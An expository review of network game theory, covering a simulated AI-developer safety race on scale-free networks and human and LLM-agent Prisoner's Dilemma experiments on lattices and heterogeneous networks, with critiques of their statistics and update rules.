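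The payoffs may explain this. When s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.5, a safe hub with ten neighbours, eight of them safe, earns 8 × 0.5 = 4. An unsafe neighbour whose only race is against the hub wins that race but earns just 0.75, so it copies the hub. As more neighbours do the same, the hub's earnings rise towards 5. An unsafe hub with the same neighbours first earns 6.75, but its earnings fall to 3.75 as the safe ones copy it. Once their neighbours have copied them, a safe hub therefore earns more than an unsafe one, and safety can spread from one hub to the next.

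The safe hub's advantage grows with p_r. When p_r is 0.65, the unsafe hub ends up earning about 2.6, while the safe one earns 5. When p_r is 0.35, the unsafe hub ends up earning about 4.9, so the safe hub has almost no lead. In the donation game, a defecting hub that has converted all its neighbours earns nothing, so the original hub effect was stronger than the effect among developers when p_r is near the low end of the safety dilemma.

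In the long race, scale-free networks made unsafe development more common. This often raised the developers' earnings, because the well-mixed population had been too cautious from their point of view. But unsafe development also increased in some cases where safety would have been better for everyone. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback, though they say it happened rarely. Hubs in the long race tended towards unsafe development whether or not it was the better collective outcome, so uneven connections don't favour safety as such.

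### One prize or many?

The result also depends on adding up payoffs over all links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of links, scale-free networks gave nearly the same results as homogeneous populations. Outcomes improved slightly in the short-race dilemma, but in part of the long race, harmful unsafe development was more common than on a lattice or in a well-mixed population. In the example above, averaging would give the safe hub 0.4 per race and its unsafe neighbour 0.75, so the hub would copy the neighbour.

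This matches what Tomassini and colleagues had found for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In an AI race, adding up payoffs means that a developer with ten rivals competes for ten separate prizes and can win all of them. Cimpeanu and colleagues have something like this in mind when they point out that some companies compete in many markets and others in only a few. If all the rivals are after the same prize, the better guide is the version of the game with N developers, where extra rivals make unsafe development more likely to spread.

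The races also cost nothing to enter, and a developer who loses the short race gets roughly zero, so an extra rival never makes it much poorer. Masuda's simulations showed that a cost for each link can remove the advantage of hubs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer who must pay for chips and staff in every market it enters faces such a cost. Cimpeanu and colleagues mention the cost of maintaining links only as a possible reason to divide payoffs by the number of links, and their main result nearly disappears under that division.

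### From the simulations to policy

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that uneven connections ease the dilemma, "thereby lessening the need for regulatory actions". They advise policymakers to study the network of developers before they act, because a rule that makes sense when developers are evenly connected might be unnecessary in the real world. They also suggest that policymakers "increase heterogeneity or diversity in the network as a way to escape tensions". They mention changing who is connected to whom and changing developers' access to information as possible methods, but leave the details to future research. Based on further simulations in which some hubs always play safe, they also propose concentrating regulation on a few well-connected developers.

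The claims in the paper are more cautious than those in its abstract. Cimpeanu and colleagues say that governance is still needed if the race is short or if its length is unknown. They admit that they can't be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like or how long the race will last. This leaves little room for lighter regulation at present, because a policymaker who doesn't know the length of the race is in one of the situations where the researchers recommend governance.

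Their evidence that the real network is uneven comes largely from studies of collaboration, such as alliances between firms and joint authorship among scientists. In the model, a link means that two developers race against each other and can also copy each other. A company may have many research partners but few direct rivals, or copy a company whose market it has never entered, so an uneven collaboration network doesn't show that the network the model describes is uneven too.

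Cimpeanu and colleagues point out another limitation: their simulated developers are either always safe or always unsafe, so none of them reacts to what a rival does. They expect that conditional strategies would change little in the short race and more in the long one, "at least in homogeneous settings". This leaves open what would happen on the scale-free networks their conclusions depend on. The evolutionary model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which was fitted to the choices of human players, does include conditional strategies.

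*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a later review that Han and Lenaerts co-wrote, notes that existing models mostly assume that the winner takes all, although open and proprietary AI systems already coexist and serve different uses. It adds that the models leave out users, whose trust or distrust could speed up a race or slow it down. Both points bear on the short race in particular. If several developers can succeed at once, a safe developer who finishes second still earns something, so the pressure to skip precautions is weaker on any network.

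## What happened when hundreds of people played on networks?

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether hubs raise cooperation among people. Most of the other experiments were much smaller and tested instead whether keeping the same neighbours helps cooperation, or whether it matters if a player's neighbours also play with each other.

### The experiment with 1,229 students

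On 20 December 2011, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 logged on from 42 secondary schools in Aragón, Spain. The researchers assigned them at random to the 625 places on the lattice and the 604 on the heterogeneous network. Students in the same computer room were rarely neighbours in the game, and the instructions identified the two actions only by colour.

In each round, a student had 20 seconds to choose one colour, which applied to all neighbours. If time ran out, the program chose for the student, repeating their previous action 90% of the time. The program made about 10% of all moves, so only about 1% of moves were switches that no student had chosen.

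The students first played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds in which the program shuffled their neighbours every time but kept each student's number of neighbours the same. The students knew only that each part would last roughly 50 to 70 rounds, so nobody could plan for the last round. They earned between €2.49 and €40.48 for about an hour's play.

After each round, students saw what their neighbours had done and earned. The program rescaled those earnings to the viewer's own number of links, to hide how many links each neighbour had. Suppose a cooperating hub had 16 neighbours, eight of whom cooperated. The hub earned 56, but a neighbour with two links saw 56/16 × 2 = 7. If that neighbour had defected and only the hub had cooperated with it, the neighbour earned 10. The hub would then appear to have earned less than the neighbour, although it had earned more than five times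 as much.

On both networks, cooperation started at around 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then fell gradually to about 30%. In the shuffled rounds it was low from the start. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and reported the average cooperation rate per student over all rounds. The standard deviation, which measures how much students differed, is in brackets.

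| Network | Fixed neighbours | Shuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.2% (20.9) |
| Heterogeneous | 40.5% (15.8) | 32.2% (20.9) |

The averages for fixed neighbours are above 30% because they include the early rounds, when cooperation was still high.

In the heterogeneous network, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no clear relation between a student's number of neighbours and how often the student cooperated. Cooperation may have fallen slightly as the number of neighbours rose from two to four, mainly in the shuffled rounds. Above four, there were too few data to show a trend.

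### Lattice against heterogeneous network

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two networks, and both groups played at the same time. Comparing the networks is therefore a fair test of the heterogeneity claim, at least for the networks and display they chose.

With fixed neighbours, students on the heterogeneous network cooperated 3.7 percentage points more often than students on the other network. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues consider the cooperation curves for the two networks nearly identical and suggest that the gap comes from a small difference in the opening rounds. If so, hubs probably didn't cause it, because students had by then seen little or nothing of what their neighbours did.

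The shuffled rounds also suggest that lasting links to hubs had little effect on cooperation. Some students still had many more neighbours than others, but the neighbours kept changing, so hubs had no lasting ones to influence. Even so, the heterogeneous group cooperated 3.0 points more, which leaves only 0.7 points of the gap in the fixed rounds that lasting links to hubs might explain. This estimate is rough because habits from the fixed rounds may have carried over into the shuffled ones.

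The researchers also supported their conclusion with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. Its P value of 0.995 would suggest excellent agreement, but the test seems to have compared the wrong numbers. The article gives the mean of the lattice sample as 0.037, about a tenth of the actual cooperation rate. This mean equals 1/27, the average height of the bars in a histogram with 27 bars that add up to 1.

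The P value also fits this explanation. The largest difference between the two distributions was 0.107, which gives a P value of 0.995 if each sample has about 28 values. With samples of 625 and 604 students, the same difference would give about 0.002. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the students on the two networks behaved alike, and the average rates are better evidence.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

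If each student had behaved independently of the others, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.7-point gap between the groups would be about 1.9 to 5.5 points. On that assumption, the gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance, though the interval doesn't show what caused it.

However, the students reacted to their neighbours, so they were not independent and the real uncertainty is larger, though the published figures don't show by how much. If the standard error doubled, the interval would run from about 0 to 7.4 points. The data could easily contain an effect of five points, but they are much harder to reconcile with one of 20 or 30 points, which is closer to what the hub simulations would suggest.

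Even the wider interval does not include chance variation between runs of a whole network. The researchers ran each network only once, so they could not measure how much the outcome would vary with other students. This matters especially for heterogeneous networks, where early luck can decide the outcome of a simulation. If human populations behaved like that, an average over many runs could show an effect that a single run had missed.

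There were also very few hubs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues made the number of students with k neighbours proportional to 1/k^2.7. For 604 students, this formula gives the following approximate numbers:

| Neighbours | Students |
|---|---|
| 2 | 345 |
| 3 | 116 |
| 4 | 53 |
| 5 to 9 | 73 |
| 10 to 16 | 17 |

The experiment had only 17 hubs (students with ten or more neighbours), too few to reliably detect a small difference between their cooperation rate and that of other students. Even if all students acted independently, the difference would have to be about 11 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment would miss a five-point difference about three times in four. Detecting five points reliably would take about 80 hubs, and therefore a network of about 2,800 people.

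The hubs were also small, with 16 links at most. A Barabási–Albert network of 1,000 members with four links on average, like those in the AI race model, usually has at least one hub with several dozen links. The experiment therefore can't rule out a stronger effect with larger hubs.

The formula also implies that people in the heterogeneous network had about 3.2 neighbours on average, compared with four on the lattice, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of variation in the number of neighbours. This difference is unlikely to have hidden a benefit of heterogeneity, because under the b/c > k rule, having fewer neighbours makes cooperation easier, which would have favoured the heterogeneous network.

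A more serious problem for the comparison with theory is that the students saw earnings adjusted for the number of links. This adjustment removes most of the hub effect even among simulated agents. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether an uneven network is enough to raise cooperation, but a weak test of what people do when they can see a hub's high total earnings. Showing total earnings might have changed nothing, though, since the students' choices did not depend on the earnings they saw.

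### Fixed against shuffled neighbours

Students cooperated more often with fixed neighbours than with shuffled ones, by 7.6 percentage points on the lattice and 8.3 on the heterogeneous network. This gap may not support the fixed-network claim, because the same students played the shuffled rounds second, after watching cooperation collapse for 51 rounds. The shuffling, that experience, or both could have caused the gap.

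Most of the difference in cooperation between the fixed and shuffled parts comes from the early rounds. Cooperation in the fixed part started at 60% and fell to about 30% by the end, close to the average in the shuffled part. So the question is why the shuffled part didn't also start at 60%.

A smaller experiment suggests that experience is part of the answer. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students from an engineering campus near Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice. Each had eight neighbours and played for the same payoffs as the students in Aragón, counted in euro cents. The students played three parts in a row:

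| Part | Rounds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 47 | Began above 50% and levelled off after about 25 rounds |
| Shuffled neighbours | 60 | Stayed around 20% throughout |
| Fixed neighbours, new positions | 58 | Began at 32% and soon fell back |

When fixed neighbours returned, cooperation rose from around 20% to 32%. Some students evidently thought it worth cooperating again with people they would keep meeting. But cooperation began about 20 percentage points lower than in the first period with fixed neighbours, although the conditions were the same apart from the students' positions. Experience alone can therefore greatly lower the starting level of cooperation. The number of students who defected in every round rose from 15 in the first part to 38 in the second and was still 33 in the third.

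After the early rounds, cooperation was about the same in all three parts. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues also simulated agents who copied their best-earning neighbour on a lattice of the same size. Depending on the starting positions, cooperation among these agents either died out or came close to 100%, and never settled at the low but steady level found among the students.

Using separate groups for the two conditions avoids the problem of order. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues did this in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), the 400-player experiment that Grujić, Röhl and colleagues later reanalysed. The players were first-semester biology students at three German universities, recruited in 2003 and 2004. They played 25 rounds in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice.

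Cooperation began at 70.0% in the fixed groups and 70.6% in the shuffled groups, then declined in both. Traulsen and colleagues found a significant difference between the two only in the fourth round, and it was no longer significant once they corrected for testing every round. In Aragón, cooperation in the shuffled rounds might well have begun much higher too if the students had played those rounds first.

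Earnings show roughly how large the difference was, because a group's average earnings in this game depend only on how often its members cooperate. Over 25 rounds, each player would earn €10 if nobody ever cooperated and €30 if everyone always did. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reported median earnings of €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with shuffled ones. If the averages were close to the medians, people cooperated about 27% of the time in the fixed groups and 25% in the shuffled groups.

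This comparison is cleaner than the one in Aragón, and the difference is smaller. But a 4 × 4 lattice leaves little room for clusters of cooperators, and shuffling was less thorough than in a large population, because any two players still had a 4 in 15 chance of being neighbours in the next round. In both the German and the Madrid experiments, the general version of b/c was also lower than the number of neighbours, so the theory didn't predict stable cooperation even on a fixed lattice.

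### Networks with other shapes

Two further experiments varied the pattern of links while keeping the average number of neighbours the same. In *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, Cassar (2007) had groups of 18 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 80 rounds. The "local" network was a ring in which each player was linked to the two nearest people on either side. The "small-world" network was the same ring with a few links moved to more distant players. The third network had random links.

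Cooperation was hard to reach on all three networks and lowest on the small-world one. Everyone on the local network had four neighbours, while the number varied slightly on the small-world and random networks. So the result is no evidence that slight variation helps cooperation, but groups of 18 are too small to contain real hubs.

Even the finding about small-world networks may not hold. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, point out that Cassar had only three groups for each network and that groups that began with more cooperation tended to stay ahead. The differences at the end were about as large as those in the first 20 rounds. Treating the 80 rounds as independent evidence makes such a lead look more significant than it is. When Cassar accounted for the session each group played in, the effects of network structure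 were no longer significant.

Suri and Watts ran an online experiment with a public goods game. Each player receives 10 points per round and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies each contribution and divides it equally among the contributor and their neighbours. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their points.

All players had five neighbours. What varied was clustering, the share of a player's neighbours who were also neighbours of each other. In 23 games with 24 people each, the researchers compared five network shapes:

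| Network | Clustering | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups of six | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two separate groups of twelve | 0.80 | 3 |
| Ring of four tightly linked groups | 0.60 | 8 |
| Small-world network | 0.41 | 4 |
| Random links, five per player | 0.09 | 4 |

Contributions declined over the ten rounds in much the same way on every network. The researchers tested each round separately and found no significant difference between the network shapes (the smallest P value was 0.17). With so few games per shape, they could have detected only fairly large differences.

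This experiment tests whether tight clusters protect cooperation. Some of the networks had such clusters from the start, but the clusters didn't keep contributions up. The experiment doesn't test either of the two main claims, because everyone had the same number of links and nobody's neighbours changed during a game.

A single game can also be misleading. Two games on the ring of groups had unusually high contributions, and the researchers ran more games on that network to reduce the uncertainty. If they had run only one game on the ring, and it had been one of these two, the ring might have seemed to promote cooperation. Results should vary less between networks of 600 people than between groups of 24, but nobody has measured how much less.

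Suri and Watts recruited players from an online labour market, and the average age in the pool was 32. This makes it less likely that network shape failed to matter in the other experiments only because the players were students. They also found similar contributions whether they paid one cent or half a cent per point. Both amounts are tiny, and even the students in Aragón could earn only about €40, so none of these experiments shows how people behave when the stakes are high.

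### Experiments since 2012

The later experiments still did not test networks with hubs, which is the main gap. *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods* (2020) describes a public goods experiment on three networks: a lattice, a random network with four links per player, and a random network where half the players had three links and half had five. Links were unevenly distributed in the third network, but no player had more than five, so it had no hubs.

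*Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025) notes that experiments had still not confirmed the predicted benefit of heterogeneous networks. It reports a different kind of test, based on the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, both get nothing. The researchers identified responders who cared strongly about fairness and gave them the positions with many links. Their neighbours made fairer offers, and fairness increased across the network.

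This is the best evidence so far that hubs can matter when people play. But the ultimatum game isn't the kind of social dilemma used in the simulations, because a responder can punish an unfair proposer directly by rejecting the offer. The benefit also depended on who held the hubs, and both the standard simulations and the Aragón experiment assigned those positions at random.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the Aragón experiment in 2026, replacing the people with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They tried nine models on the lattice and chose the one whose overall cooperation rate was closest to the students'. With fixed neighbours, its agents cooperated 29.1% of the time on the lattice and 31.4% on the heterogeneous network, so the network's shape again made little difference. With shuffled neighbours, the rates were 23.8% and 36.1%.

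The agents' 12-point gap with shuffled neighbours is much larger than the students' 3-point gap, and lasting links to hubs can't explain it. The agents also reacted to their neighbours' choices differently than people did. The agreement between the two experiments on fixed networks is therefore weak evidence about people and can't replace a second run with human players. That run would be most informative if it included larger hubs, several independent networks of each shape, and a condition where players can see their neighbours' total earnings.

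## How do people decide, and why might that cancel the effect of a network?

In the hub simulations, cooperation spreads because agents copy neighbours who earn more. People in the experiments seem to have based their next choice on what they and their neighbours had just done, and little if at all on what the neighbours had earned. If people decide this way, a hub's high earnings can't spread its strategy.

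### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues first reported the pattern in the Madrid experiment and called it moody conditional cooperation. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. After defecting, players were unlikely to cooperate whatever their neighbours had done, and if anything were slightly less likely to when more neighbours had cooperated, as if they meant to keep exploiting them.

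Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern in Aragón, among students with two, three and four neighbours alike. They fitted straight lines to the choices students made with fixed neighbours, which give these chances of cooperating in the next round:

| Network and the student's last choice | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, cooperated | 46% | 58% |
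| Lattice, defected | 35% | 20% |
| Heterogeneous, cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Heterogeneous, defected | 31% | 28% |

Students responded modestly to their neighbours. For those who had just cooperated, going from no cooperating neighbours to a full set raised the chance of cooperating again by about 12 percentage points. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, the researchers moved each student's whole sequence of choices to a random position in the network, repeated this a million times and recalculated the chances. The effect of neighbours disappeared in the shuffled data, which suggests that the original effect was real.

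The gap between students who had just cooperated and students who had just defected remained after the shuffling, because each student's own choices stayed in order. This gap is weaker evidence of moods than it looks. Suppose half the players cooperate at random in 60% of rounds and the other half in 20%. None of them has moods, but across all players the chance of cooperating would be 50% after cooperation and 33% after defection, because most of those who have just cooperated belong to the first half.

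A few students cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, while a sizeable group cooperated in fewer than 20%. The researchers therefore describe the population as a mixture of steady cooperators, steady defectors and moody conditional cooperators. Individual rates varied almost continuously, so the boundaries between these types are drawn partly for convenience.

### Did neighbours' earnings matter?

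Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues looked at the largest difference in earnings per link that each student saw between cooperating and defecting neighbours. This difference had the same distribution whether the student then cooperated or defected, so it didn't help predict the choice.

*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) tested two copying rules on the lattice data from Germany, Madrid and Aragón. Under one rule, players copy the highest earner around them. Players' choices matched that rule in 63% to 76% of cases, but this is weak evidence of copying because the highest earner is nearly always a defector, so anyone who defects for any reason appears to be copying the best. Matches were about as common when the researchers randomly shuffled the players' positions in the data. In the German data, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues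 had found slightly more matches than chance would produce, so a little copying of this kind remains possible.

Under the other rule, which the AI race model uses, an agent becomes more likely to copy a neighbour as the neighbour's lead grows. The German data had seemed to support this rule. Traulsen and colleagues found that players switched more often when the best-earning neighbour with the opposite choice was further ahead, and they estimated β, the strength of this response, at 1.2.

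β depends on the units of the payoffs, so the German players' β of 1.2 and the AI race model's β of 1 describe different behaviour even though the numbers are close. The German players earned at most €1.60 per round, and with β = 1.2 a player copies a neighbour who is €1 ahead 77% of the time. In the AI race model, where payoffs often differ by tens of units, agents copy a higher earner almost every time.

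Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also doubt that the German players were responding to earnings at all. A cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns little and sees defectors earning much more, but under the moody rule that player is likely to defect regardless of earnings. When the researchers compared only players with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the size of the earnings gap was no longer linked to switching. Simulated agents that followed the moody rule, which ignores earnings, reproduced most of the apparent link between earnings and switching, while agents that copied higher earners did not reproduce the moody pattern.

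The best evidence on the other side comes from *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020). Lenaerts also worked on the hub simulations and the AI race model. In the experiment, 144 people played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. Eighty of them saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices.

Players were more likely to switch when a neighbour was earning more, especially if they could see the earnings. In the fitted model, a player with no earnings gap had about a 29% chance of switching. With neighbours 10 points ahead, the chance was about 35% for players who couldn't see the earnings and 44% for those who could. The rise to 35% supports the sceptics, because players can't respond to a gap they don't see. The further rise to 44% suggests that visible earnings do matter. This effect is less certain than the published P values imply,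 because the analysis treats 7,200 choices by 144 people in nine groups as independent.

Even if people respond to earnings, this may not help cooperation. Defectors earned more than cooperators in both versions of the experiment, so players who copied high earners mostly copied defection. Overall cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both versions.

### Why the network drops out

A simple calculation shows what happens if everyone follows a moody rule. Let x be the share of players who cooperated in the last round. Suppose, for illustration, that players cooperate with a chance of 0.4 + 0.4x if they cooperated last time and 0.2 if they defected. The share in the next round is then

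x(0.4 + 0.4x) + 0.2(1 − x).

Cooperation stops changing when this equals x, which happens at x = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. Starting from 60%, cooperation falls to 46%, 38%, 33% and 31% in the next four rounds. This resembles the early drop in the experiments.

The rule uses the share of a player's neighbours who cooperate, not the number of links, k. A player with one cooperator among four neighbours therefore acts just like a hub with four among sixteen. The rule doesn't use payoffs either, so the hub's higher earnings make no difference.

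The calculation treats each player's neighbours as an average sample of the population. But cooperators may have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do, since cooperators tend to keep cooperating when their neighbours cooperate. This clustering would raise cooperation only slightly. If the share of cooperators around a cooperator were 10 percentage points above the average, the steady level would rise from 29% to about 32%.

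The network's effect may also cancel because the chance of cooperating rises in a straight line as more of a player's neighbours cooperate. If players instead cooperated only when most of their neighbours did, the number of links would matter a great deal. With 30% of the population cooperating, a player with three neighbours would find a cooperating majority about 22% of the time, and a player with fifteen only 5% of the time. The published fits are straight lines, but the experiments had too few people with many neighbours to show whether they respond differently.

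Finally, the calculation assumes that steady cooperators are no more likely than others to occupy the hubs. This is reasonable for the experiments, which assigned positions at random. The calculation also assumes that nobody's habits change, which is doubtful because more and more students in Aragón became defectors as the game went on.

### A prediction and a wider test

The same calculation with the fitted lines from Aragón gives steady cooperation levels of about 37% on the lattice and 39% on the heterogeneous network, close to the students' average rates. This is only a consistency check, because the lines and the averages come from the same choices.

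A better test is whether a rule measured in one experiment predicts the result of another. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) simulated 10,000 agents, mixing followers of the moody rule from the Madrid data with varying shares of steady cooperators and defectors. They compared a well-mixed population with a square lattice, a random network and a scale-free network. The final level of cooperation depended on the mix of types but not on the network. The network slightly affected how cooperation reached that level and strongly affected how earnings were distributed.

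The paper based its prediction on separate data. It appeared in early 2012, after the students had played in December 2011 but before the Aragón results were published, and its four authors also worked on that experiment. It correctly predicted that the two networks would reach similar levels of cooperation, but it did not predict the slow decline that followed the first drop. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute that decline to moody players giving up and becoming steady defectors.

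The simulation can't show what would happen in a more favourable game. Payoffs affect it only through the measured habits, and the researchers had no theory of how payoffs would change those habits. For instance, a higher benefit-to-cost ratio might make people more forgiving after they defect, but the simulation wouldn't reflect this unless someone measured the habits again.

Cimini and Sánchez compared rules for how agents update their strategies and concluded that the network generally stops affecting cooperation when agents ignore others' payoffs. They tested artificial networks, an email network of 1,133 university members and a network of 10,679 users of an encryption program. In their simulations of reinforcement learning, where agents repeat actions that have paid well, cooperation settled at 30% to 40% when agents had moderate expectations, near the level seen in experiments.

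In their simulations, agents who copied neighbours according to earnings, but made frequent mistakes, stayed near their initial level of cooperation on average, whatever the network. Finding no network effect among people therefore doesn't prove that they ignore earnings. They might compare earnings but respond too erratically for the network to affect cooperation.

### What the students could not see

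A serious objection to using the Aragón experiment against the hub simulations is that the simulated effect depends on total earnings, but the students saw earnings adjusted for the number of links. They may have failed to copy successful hubs because they couldn't see how much the hubs earned in total.

Showing students earnings per link instead of total earnings made a large difference to how cooperators compared with defectors. The cooperating hub in the earlier example, with 16 links, earned 56 units in a round. A defector with four links could earn at most 40, and about 85% of the students on the heterogeneous network had four links or fewer. If the screen had shown totals, the hub would have looked better off than any defector in that group. With earnings per link, a cooperator looked better off than a defector only if the share of cooperators among its neighbours was at least 1.43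 times the share among the defector's neighbours.

One can reply that the students ignored the earnings they did see, so there is little reason to expect them to have responded to totals. The lattice experiments give this limited support, because totals and earnings per link rank neighbours in the same order on a lattice, and the comparative analysis found little sign of copying there either.

But this reply covers only earnings differences of the size and kind that people have faced in experiments. A hub's total can be many times its neighbour's, while differences per link never exceed 10 units. Grujić and Lenaerts found that people responded most clearly to visible earnings when the gaps were large. On the lattices, the highest earners were nearly always defectors. The hub effect should appear when people can see a cooperator earning far more than the defectors around it, but no experiment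 described here has included that situation.

The players also knew the payoff table, which is another reason to doubt that showing totals would have produced the effect. A hub earns a lot mainly because it has many links, and copying its choice doesn't give a player those links. In the earlier donation game example, the defector whose only link is to a cooperating hub earns 3, but would earn 2 if it copied the hub. The simulated agent switches anyway because it compares totals regardless of how they were earned. A person who understands the game would have no selfish reason to switch.

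People don't always reason this way. Grujić and Lenaerts point to an earlier market experiment in which participants copied competitors more when those competitors were further ahead. Copying should also be more tempting when people don't know why someone else is doing well. The Aragón experiment therefore doesn't test the total-payoff mechanism, but that mechanism works only if people overlook something the instructions made fairly plain.

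### Other explanations for the same choices

Traulsen and colleagues explained their results without the moody rule, proposing that players copy the best earner around them but often choose at random instead. In the first round of decisions, 38% of choices didn't fit copying, and this share fell by about 4% of its value each round. Cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated still switched 28% of the time, and defectors whose neighbours had all defected switched 25% of the time.

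Random choices of this kind would break up clusters of cooperators before they could grow. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues confirmed this with simulations in which agents copied the best earner. A fixed lattice led to clusters and more cooperation when agents made no random choices, but fixing neighbours made no difference when agents chose at random as often as the players seemed to.

Unlike the moody rule, this account allows a network effect to return if people experiment less. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the German experiment, says that exploration prevents cooperation over the time spans experiments can cover. If the decline continued at the same rate, the share of choices that don't fit copying would fall from 38% to about 15% by round 25 and to 5% or 6% by round 51, when the fixed part of the Aragón experiment ended. Cooperation did not recover there, but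 even that little randomness may be enough to break up clusters.

Seemingly random choices may also have a purpose. Traulsen and colleagues note that a player surrounded by cooperators may defect to take the highest payoff before somebody else does. *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) builds such motives into a model. Its agents sometimes copy successful neighbours and sometimes try the opposite action for a while, keeping it if it earns a higher payoff. Defection usually looks better after a short trial. A longer trial gives neighbours time to copy the agent, so a defector is more likely to end up among defectors and a cooperator among cooperators. Agents that run longer trials therefore cooperate more.

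The experimental support for this model is weak. Hou and colleagues cite the German experiment as evidence that cooperators explore more than defectors, but the 28% for cooperators comes from only 45 cases and has a margin of 7 points, so it does not differ clearly from 25%. They also say that b/c exceeded the number of neighbours in the German game, but the general version of the ratio was only 3 and each player had four neighbours. They compare their model only with the broad features of the experiments and do not try to reproduce particular results.

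Reinforcement learning offers a simpler explanation that doesn't require players to look at their neighbours. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017), each simulated player compares its earnings per link with a target level. If it earned more than the target, it becomes more likely to repeat its last action, and if it earned less, it becomes more likely to change.

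This can produce the moody pattern as a by-product. Players with many cooperating neighbours earn well whether they cooperate or defect, so they keep doing what they did before. To an observer, they seem to be responding to what their neighbours did. Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, note that players in such experiments could work out their neighbours' choices from their own earnings. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether people respond to their neighbours' behaviour or to their own earnings. An experiment could distinguish the two if players' earnings no longer revealed what their neighbours had done.

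Realpe-Gómez and colleagues favour a mixture in which players learn from their earnings but also want to follow a norm of cooperation. Their model reproduces the fall in cooperation on the Aragón lattice and the variation in how often individuals cooperated. But it can't explain why the network had no effect, because the researchers assumed no effect in order to simplify the model.

Ezaki and Masuda's model addresses that question, at least for fixed and shuffled neighbours. It places 100 agents on a ring, each with two neighbours, and sets the satisfactory level at 1 per link. With b = 2 and c = 1, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 0 per link and is dissatisfied. With b = 6, the same cooperator earns 2 per link and keeps cooperating. Two neighbouring cooperators can then keep each other satisfied on a fixed ring, but shuffling separates them. So fixed neighbours raised cooperation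 when b/c was 6 but not when it was 2, and the increase shrank as agents had more neighbours.

A fixed network can help these agents cooperate even though they never see what others earn. Cimini and Sánchez's conclusion is therefore too general, at least for fixed neighbours. When agents ignore their neighbours' earnings, hubs can't spread cooperation the way they do in the simulations, but lasting relationships can still help if the benefit of cooperating is large enough.

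## When do networks make people more cooperative?

Rand and colleagues found that keeping the same neighbours can help real people cooperate, provided that cooperation creates a large benefit and each person has few neighbours. Their experiments tested a rule that theorists had derived for simulated agents, b/c > k, where b is the benefit of cooperating, c is its cost and k is the number of neighbours each person has.

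### Cooperation on a ring

The program placed players on a ring and linked each one to the nearest one, two or three people on each side, so k was 2, 4 or 6. In each round, a player could pay 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour b points, or do nothing. With two neighbours and b = 60, for example, a cooperator paid 20 points and received 60 from each neighbour who cooperated. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings. As on a lattice, it makes no difference whether the screen shows totals or earnings per link.

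In the first experiment, 109 people from a subject pool at Yale University played 50 rounds with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Seven sessions used a fixed ring and six used a shuffled control, with about eight players per session. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed rings, with no significant trend over time, and fell in the shuffled sessions. In the second half of the game, players on fixed rings cooperated significantly more than players in the shuffled sessions (P = 0.039).

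This first experiment was small. Players in the same session influence each other, so the data are closer to 13 independent observations than to 109. Rand and colleagues adjusted for this, but their method tends to understate the uncertainty with so few sessions. Shuffling was also incomplete, because in a group of eight any two players still had a 2 in 7 chance of being neighbours in the next round.

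The second experiment was much larger. Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and tried every combination of k = 2, 4 or 6 with b/c = 2, 4 or 6. They ran four sessions of each, with about 24 players per session. The game lasted 15 rounds, but the players didn't know this. Each player earned $3 for taking part and an average of 93 cents more from the game.

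In three of the nine combinations, b/c was greater than k: a ratio of 4 or 6 with two neighbours, and a ratio of 6 with four. Across these three combined, cooperation stopped declining in the second half of the game, while it kept falling in the other six. By the last round, people cooperated more in these three combinations than in the other six (P = 0.002), and more than in the three where b/c equalled k (P = 0.034).

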